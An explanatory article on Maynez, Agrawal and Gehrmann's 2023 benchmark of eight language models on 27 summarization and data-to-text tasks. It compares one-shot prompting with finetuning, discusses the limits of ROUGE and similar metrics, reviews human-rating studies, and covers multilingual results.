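# Sebastian Gehrmann's benchmark of large language models on summarization and data-to-text generation

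## What the benchmark set out to measure and how it was built

Conditional generation means writing a text from a given input, for example, summarizing a news article or describing a table in a sentence. Language models are widely used for this, but their output is hard to score because one article has many acceptable summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023) compared eight language models on 27 such tasks, using only automatic scores. They presented the work as the first large-scale benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scores for comparing models) of pretrained language models on conditional generation.

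Sebastian Gehrmann, the paper's last author, developed evaluation methods for text-writing models at Google from 2020 to 2022 and then became head of language technology at Bloomberg, the financial data company. He is listed as technical strategist for responsible AI in his September 2024 CV and as Head of Responsible AI on AI Data Analytics Network's speaker page for a November 2025 event.

### Model designs and ways of using them

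A language model is a neural network that predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Some language models, such as Google's T5, are encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the whole input and another writes the output. In pretraining, T5 learned to restore stretches of text that had been cut out of a passage. Decoder-only models, such as Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, have a single part that treats the input as the beginning of a text and continues it token by token.

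Until about 2020, the usual way to get summaries from a pretrained model was to finetune it, or train it further on many examples of one task. A model finetuned on thousands of article-summary pairs learns the usual length and phrasing of the dataset's summaries as well as the task. Larger decoder-only models made few-shot learning possible, which needs no further training. The user puts one or more worked examples in the prompt, adds the new input, and lets the model continue. Maynez and colleagues used a single example, which is called one-shot prompting.

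### Why the usual scores fit prompted models badly

Datasets for conditional generation pair each input with a reference text written by a person, and automatic metrics score a model's output by its similarity to that reference. Maynez and colleagues point out that such metrics penalize a system whose style differs from that of the references. This puts prompted models at a disadvantage because they see at most one example of the style, while finetuned models can learn it during training. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a prompted model wrote a bad summary or a good one in a different style.

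Most developers had avoided the difficulty by testing little of what their models wrote. According to Maynez and colleagues, GPT-3's developers tested generation only through machine translation, while Google tested it only through short answers to questions for GLaM and not at all for its dialogue model LaMDA. PaLM, in 2022, was the first large model of this kind that its developers tested on a broad set of summarization and data-to-text tasks, the latter of which take structured data such as a table or an attribute list as input. Maynez and Gehrmann both co-wrote the PaLM paper, so the benchmark extends work they had already begun. It also complements HELM, a 2022 project to standardize the evaluation of language models, which covered a very wide range of tasks but used only few-shot prompts.

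Human raters can recognize a good summary in an unfamiliar style, and the HELM team concluded that evaluating generated text requires them. But nobody can convene raters for every new checkpoint of a model in training, or rerun every past comparison whenever a new model comes out. Maynez and colleagues therefore asked whether reference-based automatic scores can still rank systems reliably, a narrower question than whether the outputs are good.

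### Earlier work: GEM and the survey of evaluation

Gehrmann had already worked on this problem in *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a "living benchmark" of eleven datasets in 18 languages. GEM stands for Generation, Evaluation and Metrics. Its organizers planned to retire tasks once models had solved them and to add better metrics as these appeared, so that researchers would stop competing for a single leaderboard score. They objected that most work tested only English, and that the standard metric, ROUGE, can give high marks to fluent but unfaithful text if it shares enough words with the reference.

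Seven of the eight datasets in the 2023 benchmark come from those eleven, so the way Gehrmann and colleagues chose and cleaned them affected what the later study could measure. Participants proposed 35 datasets and then voted. Only two non-English datasets ranked in the top 15, although the organizers had set out to favor other languages. XSum pairs news articles with their own opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. A model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported facts, so the team trained a classifier on 500 pairs that people had checked for faithfulness and kept only the pairs it confidently accepted. The team also removed duplicates and wrong-language items from the news dataset MLSum, including 7,417 examples from the Spanish part, and re-split WikiLingua, a dataset of how-to articles, so that no test article had a counterpart in the training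 data of another language.

In GEM's first results, an older type of recurrent network scored 58.9 on ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, on a task of describing restaurants, while a small T5 scored 56.4. When an older design without large-scale pretraining matches or beats a newer one, either the task is easy or the metric no longer detects the difference. A task is saturated when models score too much alike for the metric to separate them, and the 2023 study was designed to look for saturation.

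*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) followed GEM and surveyed the obstacles to evaluating generated text. Maynez and colleagues took from it their policy of reporting both overlap metrics, which count shared words or characters, and metrics that are themselves trained models. GEM grew into a workshop series. The call for its fifth edition, ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop*, held in July 2026, still describes the evaluation of language models as "far from solved".

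The 2023 paper poses three research questions:

1. How do different model architectures compare on automatic metrics? This includes whether the metrics have saturated on some tasks, and whether encoder-decoder models suit particular tasks better.
2. Which set of tasks, methods and metrics is best for monitoring improvements in a model's ability to generate text?
3. What follows for the way developers should monitor the quality of new models?

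The third question tied the paper to the "Reality Check" theme of the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where Maynez and colleagues presented it as a poster in Toronto on July 10. In response to the theme, they asked when a reported improvement is meaningful, and they criticized what they called a "release-then-test" philosophy among model developers.

### Eight datasets, 27 tasks

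A task in the benchmark is one dataset in one language, or in one language pair when the input and output languages differ. The test sizes below are per task.

| Dataset | Input | Output | Tasks | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean E2E NLG | Attributes of a restaurant | One or two sentences | 1 (English) | 4,700 |
| WebNLG 2020 | Subject-predicate-object triples | One or more sentences | 2 (English, Russian) | 1,100–1,800 |
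| ToTTo | Table with highlighted cells | One sentence | 1 (English) | 7,700 |
| Czech Restaurant | Dialogue context and a coded intent | One-sentence reply | 1 (Czech) | 842 |
| XSum | News article | Its first sentence | 1 (English) | 1,200 |
| MLSum | News article | Summary of several sentences | 2 (Spanish, German) | 10,000–13,000 |
| WikiLingua | How-to instructions in one of five languages | Section headers in English | 5 | 900–29,000 |
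| XL-Sum | News article | One sentence in the same language | 14 | 500–9,000 |

In an invented example of a data-to-text task, modeled on Clean E2E NLG, the input is "name: The Lantern; food: Italian; price: cheap; area: riverside" and the reference is "The Lantern is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river." A good output mentions all four attributes and adds nothing else. In a summarization task, the model must also decide what in the article matters.

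XL-Sum supplies 14 of the 27 tasks, so counting the tasks each model wins gives heavy weight to one-sentence news summaries. For the multilingual datasets, Maynez and colleagues took a typologically diverse selection of languages from earlier work on question answering and added the languages that WikiLingua and XL-Sum share. They left out machine translation, which already has well-established benchmarks.

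The paper gives the number of languages as 14, but its dataset table lists 16: Arabic, Bengali, Czech, English, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. The table also omits English from the XL-Sum row, although the results include an English XL-Sum task. Neither discrepancy affects the scores. With English, XL-Sum has exactly 14 languages, which may be where the figure came from.

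### Models and settings

The eight models give ten settings, four one-shot and six finetuned. Model sizes are given as the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network.

| Model | Design | Parameters | One-shot | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (small) | Decoder-only | 8 billion | Yes | Yes |
| PaLM (large) | Decoder-only | 540 billion | Yes | Yes |
| LaMDA | Decoder-only | 137 billion | Yes | No |
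| GPT-3.5 | Decoder-only | 175 billion | Yes | No |
| ST-MoE | Encoder-decoder | 269 billion (text), 32 billion (tables) | No | Yes |
| T5-XXL | Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | No | Yes |
| mT5-XXL | Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | No | Yes |
| LongT5 | Encoder-decoder | 3 billion | No | Yes |

The benchmark tests only the two PaLM models with both prompting and finetuning. Only their results show the effect of finetuning on the same model, because every other comparison between the two methods also changes the model.

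GPT-3.5 here means code-davinci-002, not the later chat product. It was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI built its instruction-following models on it, but code-davinci-002 did not have their training on human demonstrations. LaMDA is specialized for dialogue. T5 was trained mostly on English and mT5 on 101 languages, while LongT5 has a modified encoder that accepts longer inputs. All the models except GPT-3.5 came from Google, which the paper lists as the employer of its three authors.

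The paper gives two sizes for ST-MoE, 32 billion and 269 billion parameters, and does not explain the difference. ST-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters are active for any one token. Most likely, 269 billion counts all the parameters and 32 billion is the size of an ordinary model that needs a similar amount of computation to run. That would fit the paper's remark that the technique cuts computation roughly tenfold. If scores from these tables are plotted against model size, ST-MoE may be on a different scale from the other models.

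### Procedure

For the one-shot settings, Maynez and colleagues used the prompt "Summarize the following article:" for summaries and "Verbalize:" for data-to-text, translated where the task was in another language. One worked example, drawn at random from the training data, came before the new input. They did not tune the wording, because a prompt refined on one model can favor that model over the others, and their early experiments had shown the same risk with hand-picked examples. Each score therefore depends on one simple prompt, and they acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that other prompts or examples could have produced quite different results.

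The benchmark cut inputs off after 2,048 tokens. This hardly matters for restaurant descriptions, but the average MLSum article is 4,152 tokens long with mT5's tokenizer, so it loses about half its text. In finetuning, the 2,048-token limit for decoder-only models covered both input and output. Reserving 512 tokens for the output left at most 1,536 for the article.

Prompted models also tended to keep generating text after they should have stopped. The team separated the parts of the prompt with double line breaks and cut each output at the first such break, but the models often didn't follow this format and sometimes ran on to the maximum length. The team therefore also trimmed outputs at the 95th percentile of target length, the length that 95 percent of a dataset's references do not exceed. Output length affects scores on overlap metrics.

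The team finetuned the models with standard settings and did not search for better ones. From each finetuning run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest geometric mean of three ROUGE scores on validation data. This is common practice, but it means that the finetuned models, unlike the prompted ones, were selected using ROUGE before being evaluated with it.

The method of choosing tokens also varied. The encoder-decoder models used beam search with a width of four, which keeps the four most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable complete text. For PaLM and LaMDA, the team used top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten most probable, because beam search was hard to run at their scale. Differences in decoding, as well as in model design, may therefore contribute to a gap between a finetuned T5 and a finetuned PaLM. The paper puts ST-MoE in the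 sampling group and calls it decoder-only there, although its own list of models describes it as an encoder-decoder.

The test sets hold 194,844 examples in total, which makes close to two million outputs across the ten settings. The team reported that finetuning used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 200 hours.

### The metrics

Most of the scores in the paper's main text are ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence of the output and the reference. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If L is the length of that series, c the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference, then precision is P = L/c and recall is R = L/r. The reported score is the F-measure, F = 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to 2L/(c + r). The tables show it multiplied by 100.

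The reference above, "The Lantern is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river", has ten words. If a model writes "The Lantern serves cheap Italian food by the river", which has nine, the longest common subsequence is "the Lantern cheap Italian by the river", so L is 7. Precision is 7/9, recall is 7/10, and F is 14/19, or 73.7 on the paper's scale. If another model copies the reference but changes "river" to "airport", L is 9 out of ten words on each side. Its score is 90, about sixteen points higher than the first model's, even though it gives the wrong location. Averages over thousands of outputs can still rank systems sensibly if such cases even out, but a single ROUGE-L score is a poor measure of a single text's quality.

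The paper also reports ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Standard ROUGE splits and stems words by English rules, so for other languages Maynez and colleagues first divided the text with SentencePiece, which can break any text into pieces from a learned vocabulary, in this case mT5's. They call the result SentencePiece-ROUGE. The main results table has a mistaken heading, "SentencePiece-ROUGE-2", over the multilingual rows. These scores are correctly labeled ROUGE-L in the caption, and the appendix lists separate, lower scores for ROUGE-2.

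ChrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words, so it doesn't depend on how the text is split. BLEURT is a language model finetuned on artificial sentence pairs and on human ratings to score how close in meaning an output is to its reference. In principle, a paraphrase can score well on BLEURT even if its wording lowers its ROUGE score. Gehrmann co-authored one of the two BLEURT papers that the benchmark cites and the paper that introduced ToTTo.

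## One-shot prompting against finetuning

### Scores on the English and data-to-text tasks

The best finetuned model got a higher ROUGE-L score than the best one-shot model on every English task, but its lead varied widely. The table gives Maynez and colleagues' scores, with the best models in parentheses.

| Task | Best one-shot | Best finetuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 46.6 (PaLM 540B, GPT-3.5) | 53.1 (LongT5) | 6.5 |
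| WebNLG, English | 54.7 (PaLM 540B) | 58.0 (PaLM 540B, LongT5) | 3.3 |
| ToTTo | 51.9 (GPT-3.5) | 67.5 (PaLM 540B) | 15.6 |
| XSum | 34.0 (GPT-3.5) | 38.3 (ST-MoE) | 4.3 |
| XL-Sum, English | 27.9 (GPT-3.5) | 45.4 (ST-MoE) | 17.5 |

The table omits English WikiLingua, on which no setting scored above 8.0. Finetuned PaLM scored 35.7 when it wrote English headers for Russian how-to articles, so the English task's data or setup is probably faulty.

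Maynez and colleagues write that the gap to the best finetuned results "shrinks drastically" on data-to-text. This is true of E2E and WebNLG, but ToTTo's gap is more than three times as wide as XSum's. The three data-to-text gaps in the table average 8.5 points, modestly less than the 10.9-point average of the two news gaps. The statement is more accurate when data-to-text is compared with summarization in other languages, where most gaps exceed 20 points.

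According to the paper, the gap also grows as tasks become more complex. But complexity cannot explain why the gap is four times as wide on XL-Sum as on XSum, since both tasks involve writing one sentence about a BBC article. The amount of training data is a more likely reason. XSum has 23,000 training examples and XL-Sum up to 300,000 per language, while ToTTo has 120,000 and E2E and WebNLG have at most 35,000. The widest gaps seem to occur where finetuned models were trained on the most examples of the references' style, although five tasks are too few to confirm this.

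Finetuning raised PaLM 540B's score by 3.3 points on WebNLG, 5.7 on E2E, 7.9 on XSum, 16.8 on ToTTo and 21.6 on XL-Sum. Even the much smaller PaLM 8B, when finetuned, outscored one-shot PaLM 540B on all five tasks. However, one-shot GPT-3.5 beat finetuned mT5 and finetuned PaLM 8B on XSum, and one-shot GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B both beat finetuned T5 and mT5 on WebNLG.

### Model size, design and saturation

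All six finetuned models scored between 51.5 and 53.1 on E2E, with the small PaLM slightly ahead of the large one. Maynez and colleagues take results like this as a sign that several tasks have saturated. They think comparing finetuned models on these tasks is no longer productive, but that the tasks can still yield insights about prompted models. The E2E scores support this, since one-shot PaLM scored 37.7 at the small size and 46.6 at the large. Finetuned scores on ToTTo are also close together, ranging from 65.5 to 67.5.

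On WebNLG, by contrast, finetuned scores run from 47.7 for mT5 to 58.0. LongT5 beat the larger T5 by 7.2 points, although an encoder built for long texts should not help with inputs only a few triples long. T5 may have trained badly on this task with the standard settings.

Both size and architecture seemed to affect summarization performance. Finetuned T5, with 11 billion parameters, matched finetuned PaLM, with 540 billion, at 36.5 on XSum and came within 1.2 points of it on XL-Sum. The small PaLM, the closest to T5 in size, trailed T5 by 5.1 points on XSum and 8.5 on XL-Sum. Maynez and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models have an architectural disadvantage that a vast increase in scale can offset.

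The difference in decoding methods weakens this conclusion. T5 used beam search while PaLM sampled, and sampling unlikely words tends to move the output further from the reference's wording. With the same decoding, the large PaLM might have beaten T5 on XSum, and the small one might have trailed by less. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole deficit, because the small PaLM also sampled on data-to-text, where it equalled T5 on E2E, trailed it by 0.3 points on ToTTo and led by 6.0 on WebNLG. But this is weak evidence, because sampling can do less damage in short, formulaic sentences. Comparisons between one-shot and finetuned PaLM avoid the problem because both used sampling.

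In finetuning, PaLM was also limited to 1,536 tokens of the article, against T5's 2,048. That can't have mattered much on XSum, whose articles average 431 words according to Goyal, Li and Durrett's *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022). The benchmark paper gives average lengths of 1,845 tokens for XSum articles and 153 for references, but the references average only 23 words, so these lengths are probably in characters. If so, the 2,048-token limit removed far less of the MLSum articles than the paper's figures imply.

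### The effect of output length

One-shot outputs were often much too long. Across all tasks, they averaged two to three times the length of the references, while finetuned models' outputs averaged about 80 percent of the reference length. Encoder-decoder models use a special token to end a text, but decoder-only models do not always learn to do so in pretraining, and the line breaks in the prompt were an unreliable substitute.

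Extra length lowers ROUGE-L even when the added words are harmless. If a reference has ten words, an output of eight words that shares six of them in order scores 2 × 6 / (8 + 10) = 0.67. An output of 25 words that shares eight in order scores 2 × 8 / (25 + 10) = 0.46. The longer output covers more of the reference but scores 21 points lower on the paper's scale.

The formula also limits scores by length. An output k times as long as its reference, with k at least 1, can score at most 2/(k + 1), which it reaches by containing the entire reference. The maximum is 0.67 at twice the reference's length and 0.50 at three times, while an output at 80 percent of the length can still reach 0.89. One-shot PaLM's average of 54.7 on WebNLG would be impossible if every output were three times as long as its reference, so the overrun must have varied, and length alone may explain some of the variation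 in the gaps between tasks.

BLEURT, which scores closeness in meaning, does not divide by word counts in this way. Finetuned models still led on all five tasks, by 2.1 points on WebNLG, 4.2 on E2E, 5.1 on XSum, 8.4 on ToTTo and 11.9 on XL-Sum. BLEURT and ROUGE points aren't equivalent, but ranking the tasks by the size of the lead gives nearly the same order on both metrics. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the finetuned models' lead. But BLEURT also compares outputs with references, so it can't show whether people would prefer the finetuned outputs.

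### Human ratings of one-shot and finetuned PaLM

*SEAHORSE* (Clark et al., 2023), which Gehrmann and Maynez co-authored, contains human ratings of 96,645 summaries in six languages. The articles came from the four summarization datasets in Gehrmann's benchmark. The summaries came from nine sources: the human-written references, six T5 and mT5 models (two of them deliberately undertrained), and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in one-shot and finetuned form.

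Raters first saw only the summary and judged whether it was comprehensible, free of needless repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged attribution (whether the article supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. They never compared a summary with the reference. The raters were full-time annotators who had trained on summaries with known ratings. When two of them judged the same summary, they gave the same answer 82 percent of the time, but only about 70 percent on the questions that required the article.

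| Share of "yes" answers | One-shot PaLM | Finetuned PaLM | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Free of repetition | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grammatical | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Attribution | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Main ideas | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Concise | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Finetuned PaLM did better on every question except attribution. So for this model, finetuning improved the summaries themselves as well as their resemblance to the references, and the ROUGE ranking was right.

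Much of one-shot PaLM's deficit comes from outputs that raters couldn't understand. Raters skipped the remaining questions when they judged a summary incomprehensible, and the published shares appear to count these summaries as failures on those questions, since no system scores higher on a later question than on comprehensibility. Among comprehensible summaries, one-shot PaLM would score 0.65 for main ideas against 0.72 for the finetuned version, and 0.53 for conciseness against 0.57. Both gaps are roughly half their original size.

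According to Clark and colleagues, copying explains the exception on attribution. In 14 percent of one-shot summaries, the first fifth of the output exactly matched the beginning of the article, compared with 1 percent for finetuned PaLM. An article always supports a sentence copied from it, even if that sentence is a poor summary.

The references scored 0.54 on attribution, lower than either version of PaLM. This is likely because XSum and XL-Sum use introductory sentences as references, and these contain unsupported facts. A metric based on similarity to these references can't be relied on to measure faithfulness. Finetuned PaLM also beat the references on main ideas and conciseness, so similarity to them is a doubtful measure of quality even where it happens to rank two systems correctly.

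One-shot outputs were closer to the reference length in SEAHORSE than in the benchmark. The median one-shot summary in SEAHORSE had 254 characters, 12 percent more than the median reference, which had 227, whereas the benchmark's one-shot outputs were two to three times as long as the target. The median finetuned summary had 194 characters, or 85 percent of the median reference, which is close to the benchmark's 80 percent. SEAHORSE reports medians and the benchmark reports means, which could explain much of the one-shot difference. If nine of ten outputs have 200 characters, like their references, and the tenth has 3,000, the median output matches the reference length but the mean is 2.4 times as long. The benchmark's one-shot figure also includes data-to-text tasks and three other prompted models.

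Maynez and colleagues also don't make clear whether they measured length before or after trimming outputs at the 95th percentile of target length. Their wording suggests after, but the average length of trimmed outputs can't exceed the cut-off, so one reference in twenty would have to be at least two to three times the average reference length. That seems unlikely in datasets whose references are single sentences. If they measured before trimming, the outputs they scored were shorter than the figure suggests, and length lowered the one-shot models' scores less.

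### GPT-3 and the effect of instruction tuning

Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier with another prompted model. They compared three systems: text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions; BRIO, a leading model finetuned for news summaries; and T0, a prompted model trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets. To rule out articles that might have been in GPT-3's training data, they used 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all published in 2022. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst by their own preferences, without being given a definition of quality.

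GPT-3's summary was the majority's favorite for 58 percent of the CNN articles, BRIO's for 36 percent and T0's for 8 percent. For the BBC articles the figures were 57, 20 and 30 percent, with some ties. All three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30 percent of the articles. However, GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE-L on three of four older test sets when the researchers scored summaries of 500 articles from each. It scored 20.6 on XSum against 41.0 for BRIO, and 24.7 on CNN against 31.4. GPT-3's sentences were longer than BRIO's, but excess length can explain only a little of the gap, because GPT-3 kept to the requested number of sentences in 98 percent of cases.

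Some of GPT-3's success on the BBC articles was due to BRIO's training data. XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, so BRIO was trained only on incomplete articles. On complete ones, it produced very poor output about 30 percent of the time, and the researchers had to pick another candidate or delete the first sentence. Readers often gave false or misleading information as their reason for ranking BRIO last. The CNN result is better evidence for prompting, because BRIO had no comparable trouble there and still lost to GPT-3.

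GPT-3 and PaLM differed in instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, sometimes with human judgments of the outputs. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested its effect by having people rate summaries from ten models. Without any examples in the prompt, the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 2.65 out of 5 for coherence and 3.50 for relevance on the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. An instruction-tuned version scored 4.15 and 4.60, and even an instruction-tuned model of about 350 million parameters scored 4.02 and 4.26. Five examples closed most of the gap for the original GPT-3, raising its scores to 3.95 and 4.34. Instruction tuning apparently lets a model produce what the user wants from the instruction alone, without the examples an untuned model needs.

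Examples in the prompt can also make summaries less faithful. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged 97 percent of the best tuned model's XSum summaries faithful when the prompt contained no examples, but 77 percent when it contained five XSum references. They judged 37 percent of the references faithful, and 57 percent of the summaries from Pegasus, a model finetuned on those references. Gehrmann's benchmark also put a reference in every prompt, but it used GEM's filtered version of XSum, so the harm was probably smaller. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one could say whether finetuning or prompting works better for summaries until researchers had better training data.

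Neither PaLM nor code-davinci-002 had undergone instruction tuning, so the benchmark and SEAHORSE both describe prompting before instruction tuning became standard. The benefit of instruction tuning may depend on the model. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models. Most performed about the same with and without instruction tuning, and the untuned versions were often more factually consistent.

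### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) evaluated data-to-text generation without reference texts. Their models described Wikidata entries, ice hockey games, weather forecasts, phones and charts, with 100 test inputs for each domain. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, compared each output with its input and counted the errors. Three people checked 240 of the outputs, and their ranking of the systems agreed closely with the judge's.

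The finetuned models in this study had trained on nearly 40,000 English examples from WebNLG and none from the five test domains, so they could not gain an advantage by learning the style of the test data. The table gives the average number of errors per output for Qwen3 models.

| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
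| 32B, finetuned | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| 1.7B, finetuned | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| 1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Finetuning made the large model more accurate in four of the five domains but made the small one less accurate in four. On weather forecasts, where the inputs are thousands of tokens long, the small model's errors nearly tripled. A distilled model of the same size did much better. Song and colleagues had the finetuned 32B model write descriptions of other inputs from the test domains, added simplified and altered versions of those inputs, and trained the small model on the resulting data. The distilled model made fewer errors than prompted GPT-4.1 in every domain except weather, where GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 errors. The judge didn't count omissions as errors, but a separate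 check showed that the distilled models also covered more of the input than the other small models, so they had not become more accurate by leaving things out.

This is better evidence for finetuning than a ROUGE gap because readers would care about errors such as contradicting the input or making unsupported statements. It also shows that the benefit of finetuning depends on whether the training data suit the model and the task.

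Summarization has no comparison as clean as this. In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025), older finetuned models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which was given no examples, on ROUGE and on BERTScore, another reference-based metric. The instruction-tuned Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, beat the best of the older models by 7.4 points of ROUGE-L. The finetuned models' lead over GPT-4o is hard to interpret, because finetuned models had already outscored GPT-3 on these metrics when readers preferred GPT-3. Finetuning also does not always raise overlap scores. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), which dealt with hospital records, it improved Mistral-7B's ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, by only 0.74 percent and slightly lowered Llama's.

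Human raters did favor finetuning in *Simplify-This* (2026), a study of text simplification, choosing the finetuned output in 46.9 percent of comparisons and the prompted one in 31.5 percent. But the prompted models included BART and T5, older encoder-decoder models that are poorly suited to prompting. With one prompt, the smaller BART returned 93 percent of its inputs unchanged, yet it scored 60.1 on LENS, a trained metric for simplification, against 43.9 for the finetuned version. Copying likewise raised PaLM's attribution ratings without improving its text.

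Work on the strongest current models mostly compares them with human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other prompted models, but no finetuned systems, on five datasets that included scientific news and European Union legislation. Raters ranked the human reference above any given model's summary in 66 to 90 percent of cases. The references did better on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude did better on coherence. In the earlier ratings by Zhang and colleagues, references scored below most of the models, probably because that study used weaker references. XSum's were never written as summaries, and when Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for new ones, raters liked them about as much as the best model's.

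## Results across languages

Six of the benchmark's 27 tasks use only English. In another four, a model reads how-to articles in Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese and writes English headers for them. In the other 17, it writes in a language other than English.

### Reading other languages and writing them

Maynez and colleagues found that the large PaLM did best at writing English from foreign-language articles, while the much smaller mT5 usually did best at writing other languages. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, starting with the three cross-lingual tasks. The summarization tasks follow, ordered from mT5's largest lead over finetuned PaLM to its largest deficit. These summarization tasks come from XL-Sum unless marked.

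| Task | PaLM, one-shot | PaLM, finetuned | mT5, finetuned | T5, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 17.5 | 35.7 | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Turkish to English | 20.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Vietnamese to English | 14.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
| Korean | 18.2 | 37.3 | 45.0 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 6.9 | 31.1 | 36.5 | 10.2 |
| Thai | 8.6 | 29.5 | 34.3 | 13.7 |
| Swahili | 24.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
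| Telugu | 7.7 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 15.1 |
| Arabic | 19.0 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 15.2 |
| German (MLSum) | 21.3 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Japanese | 15.1 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 4.5 |
| Spanish (MLSum) | 14.3 | 24.5 | 25.7 | 24.3 |
| Russian | 16.1 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 17.8 |
| Indonesian | 20.4 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| Turkish | 17.7 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| Hindi | 12.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 17.4 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
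| Vietnamese | 14.9 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 27.3 |

Maynez and colleagues write that mT5 beat the other models on 10 of 14 non-English summarization tasks. Their results include 15 such tasks. mT5 won nine and tied on the Indonesian one, PaLM won four by half a point or less, and ST-MoE won the German one with 44.1. Maynez and colleagues may have counted the 14 languages instead of the tasks. mT5 reaches 10 if Indonesian and Spanish both count as wins, though it tied in Indonesian and won only one of the two Spanish tasks.

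mT5 leads on slightly fewer tasks by the other metrics, with the top score on seven of the 15 by ROUGE-2, eight by ChrF and eight by BLEURT. But in some languages, the same model leads on all four metrics. mT5 does so in Arabic, Bengali, Korean, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and PaLM does so on XL-Sum's Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese tasks.

### The pretraining explanation

Maynez and colleagues attribute the contrast to pretraining data. English made up over 99 percent of the pretraining text for T5, LongT5 and ST-MoE, and 90 percent for PaLM and LaMDA, while mT5 was trained on a deliberately multilingual corpus. The researchers did not know the English share for GPT-3.5. They suggest that models trained mainly on English are better at processing other languages than at writing them.

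PaLM and mT5 also differ in size, design and decoding method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining data. T5 and mT5 share all three, so they make a better comparison. T5 led mT5 by 1.3 points on English XL-Sum and 3.3 on XSum, but mT5 led by 3.3 points in Swahili and 11.9 in Turkish.

Pretraining data also seem to affect how well a model understands its input. The small PaLM was far behind T5 on English XL-Sum, but it beat T5 by 2.0, 4.3 and 6.2 points when summarizing Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese articles in English. Even a 10 percent share of other languages and code in pretraining may have helped the small PaLM understand these articles.

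The shares don't explain why mT5's lead is wide in Bengali and absent in Hindi. Maynez and colleagues don't break down the pretraining text by language, so readers can't check whether PaLM saw much more Hindi than Bengali. The finetuning data could also be responsible. XL-Sum's training sets range from 1,300 to 300,000 examples, and a model that learned a language well in pretraining should need fewer examples.

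Maynez and colleagues also credit longer input for LongT5's results on WikiLingua and MLSum, where it beat the larger T5. Its lead was 5.8 points on Vietnamese-to-English summarization and 2.9 on Russian-to-English, but only 0.2 on German MLSum. LongT5 also beat T5 on English WebNLG, where inputs are very short, so something other than input length probably contributed.

### One-shot prompting outside English

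Prompting fell further behind finetuning, in relative terms, when the output was not English. On English XL-Sum, the large PaLM scored 22.7 with one-shot prompting and 44.3 with finetuning, so the one-shot score was 51 percent of the finetuned score. Across XL-Sum's 13 other languages, this ratio averaged about 40 percent. It was lowest for Bengali (22 percent), Telugu, Hindi and Thai, and highest for Swahili (67 percent). The absolute gain from finetuning was similar, averaging 22.4 points outside English compared with 21.6 in English.

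Finetuning did not raise BLEURT scores by an unusually large amount in the four weakest languages. It added 15.3 points in Bengali and between 14 and 17 in the other three, compared with 20.8 in English. In all four, one-shot GPT-3.5 beat one-shot PaLM on ROUGE-L by 3.1 to 5.4 points but lost to it on BLEURT by 6.7 to 14.4. If PaLM's outputs were especially long in these languages, that would lower its scores on overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L more than its BLEURT scores.

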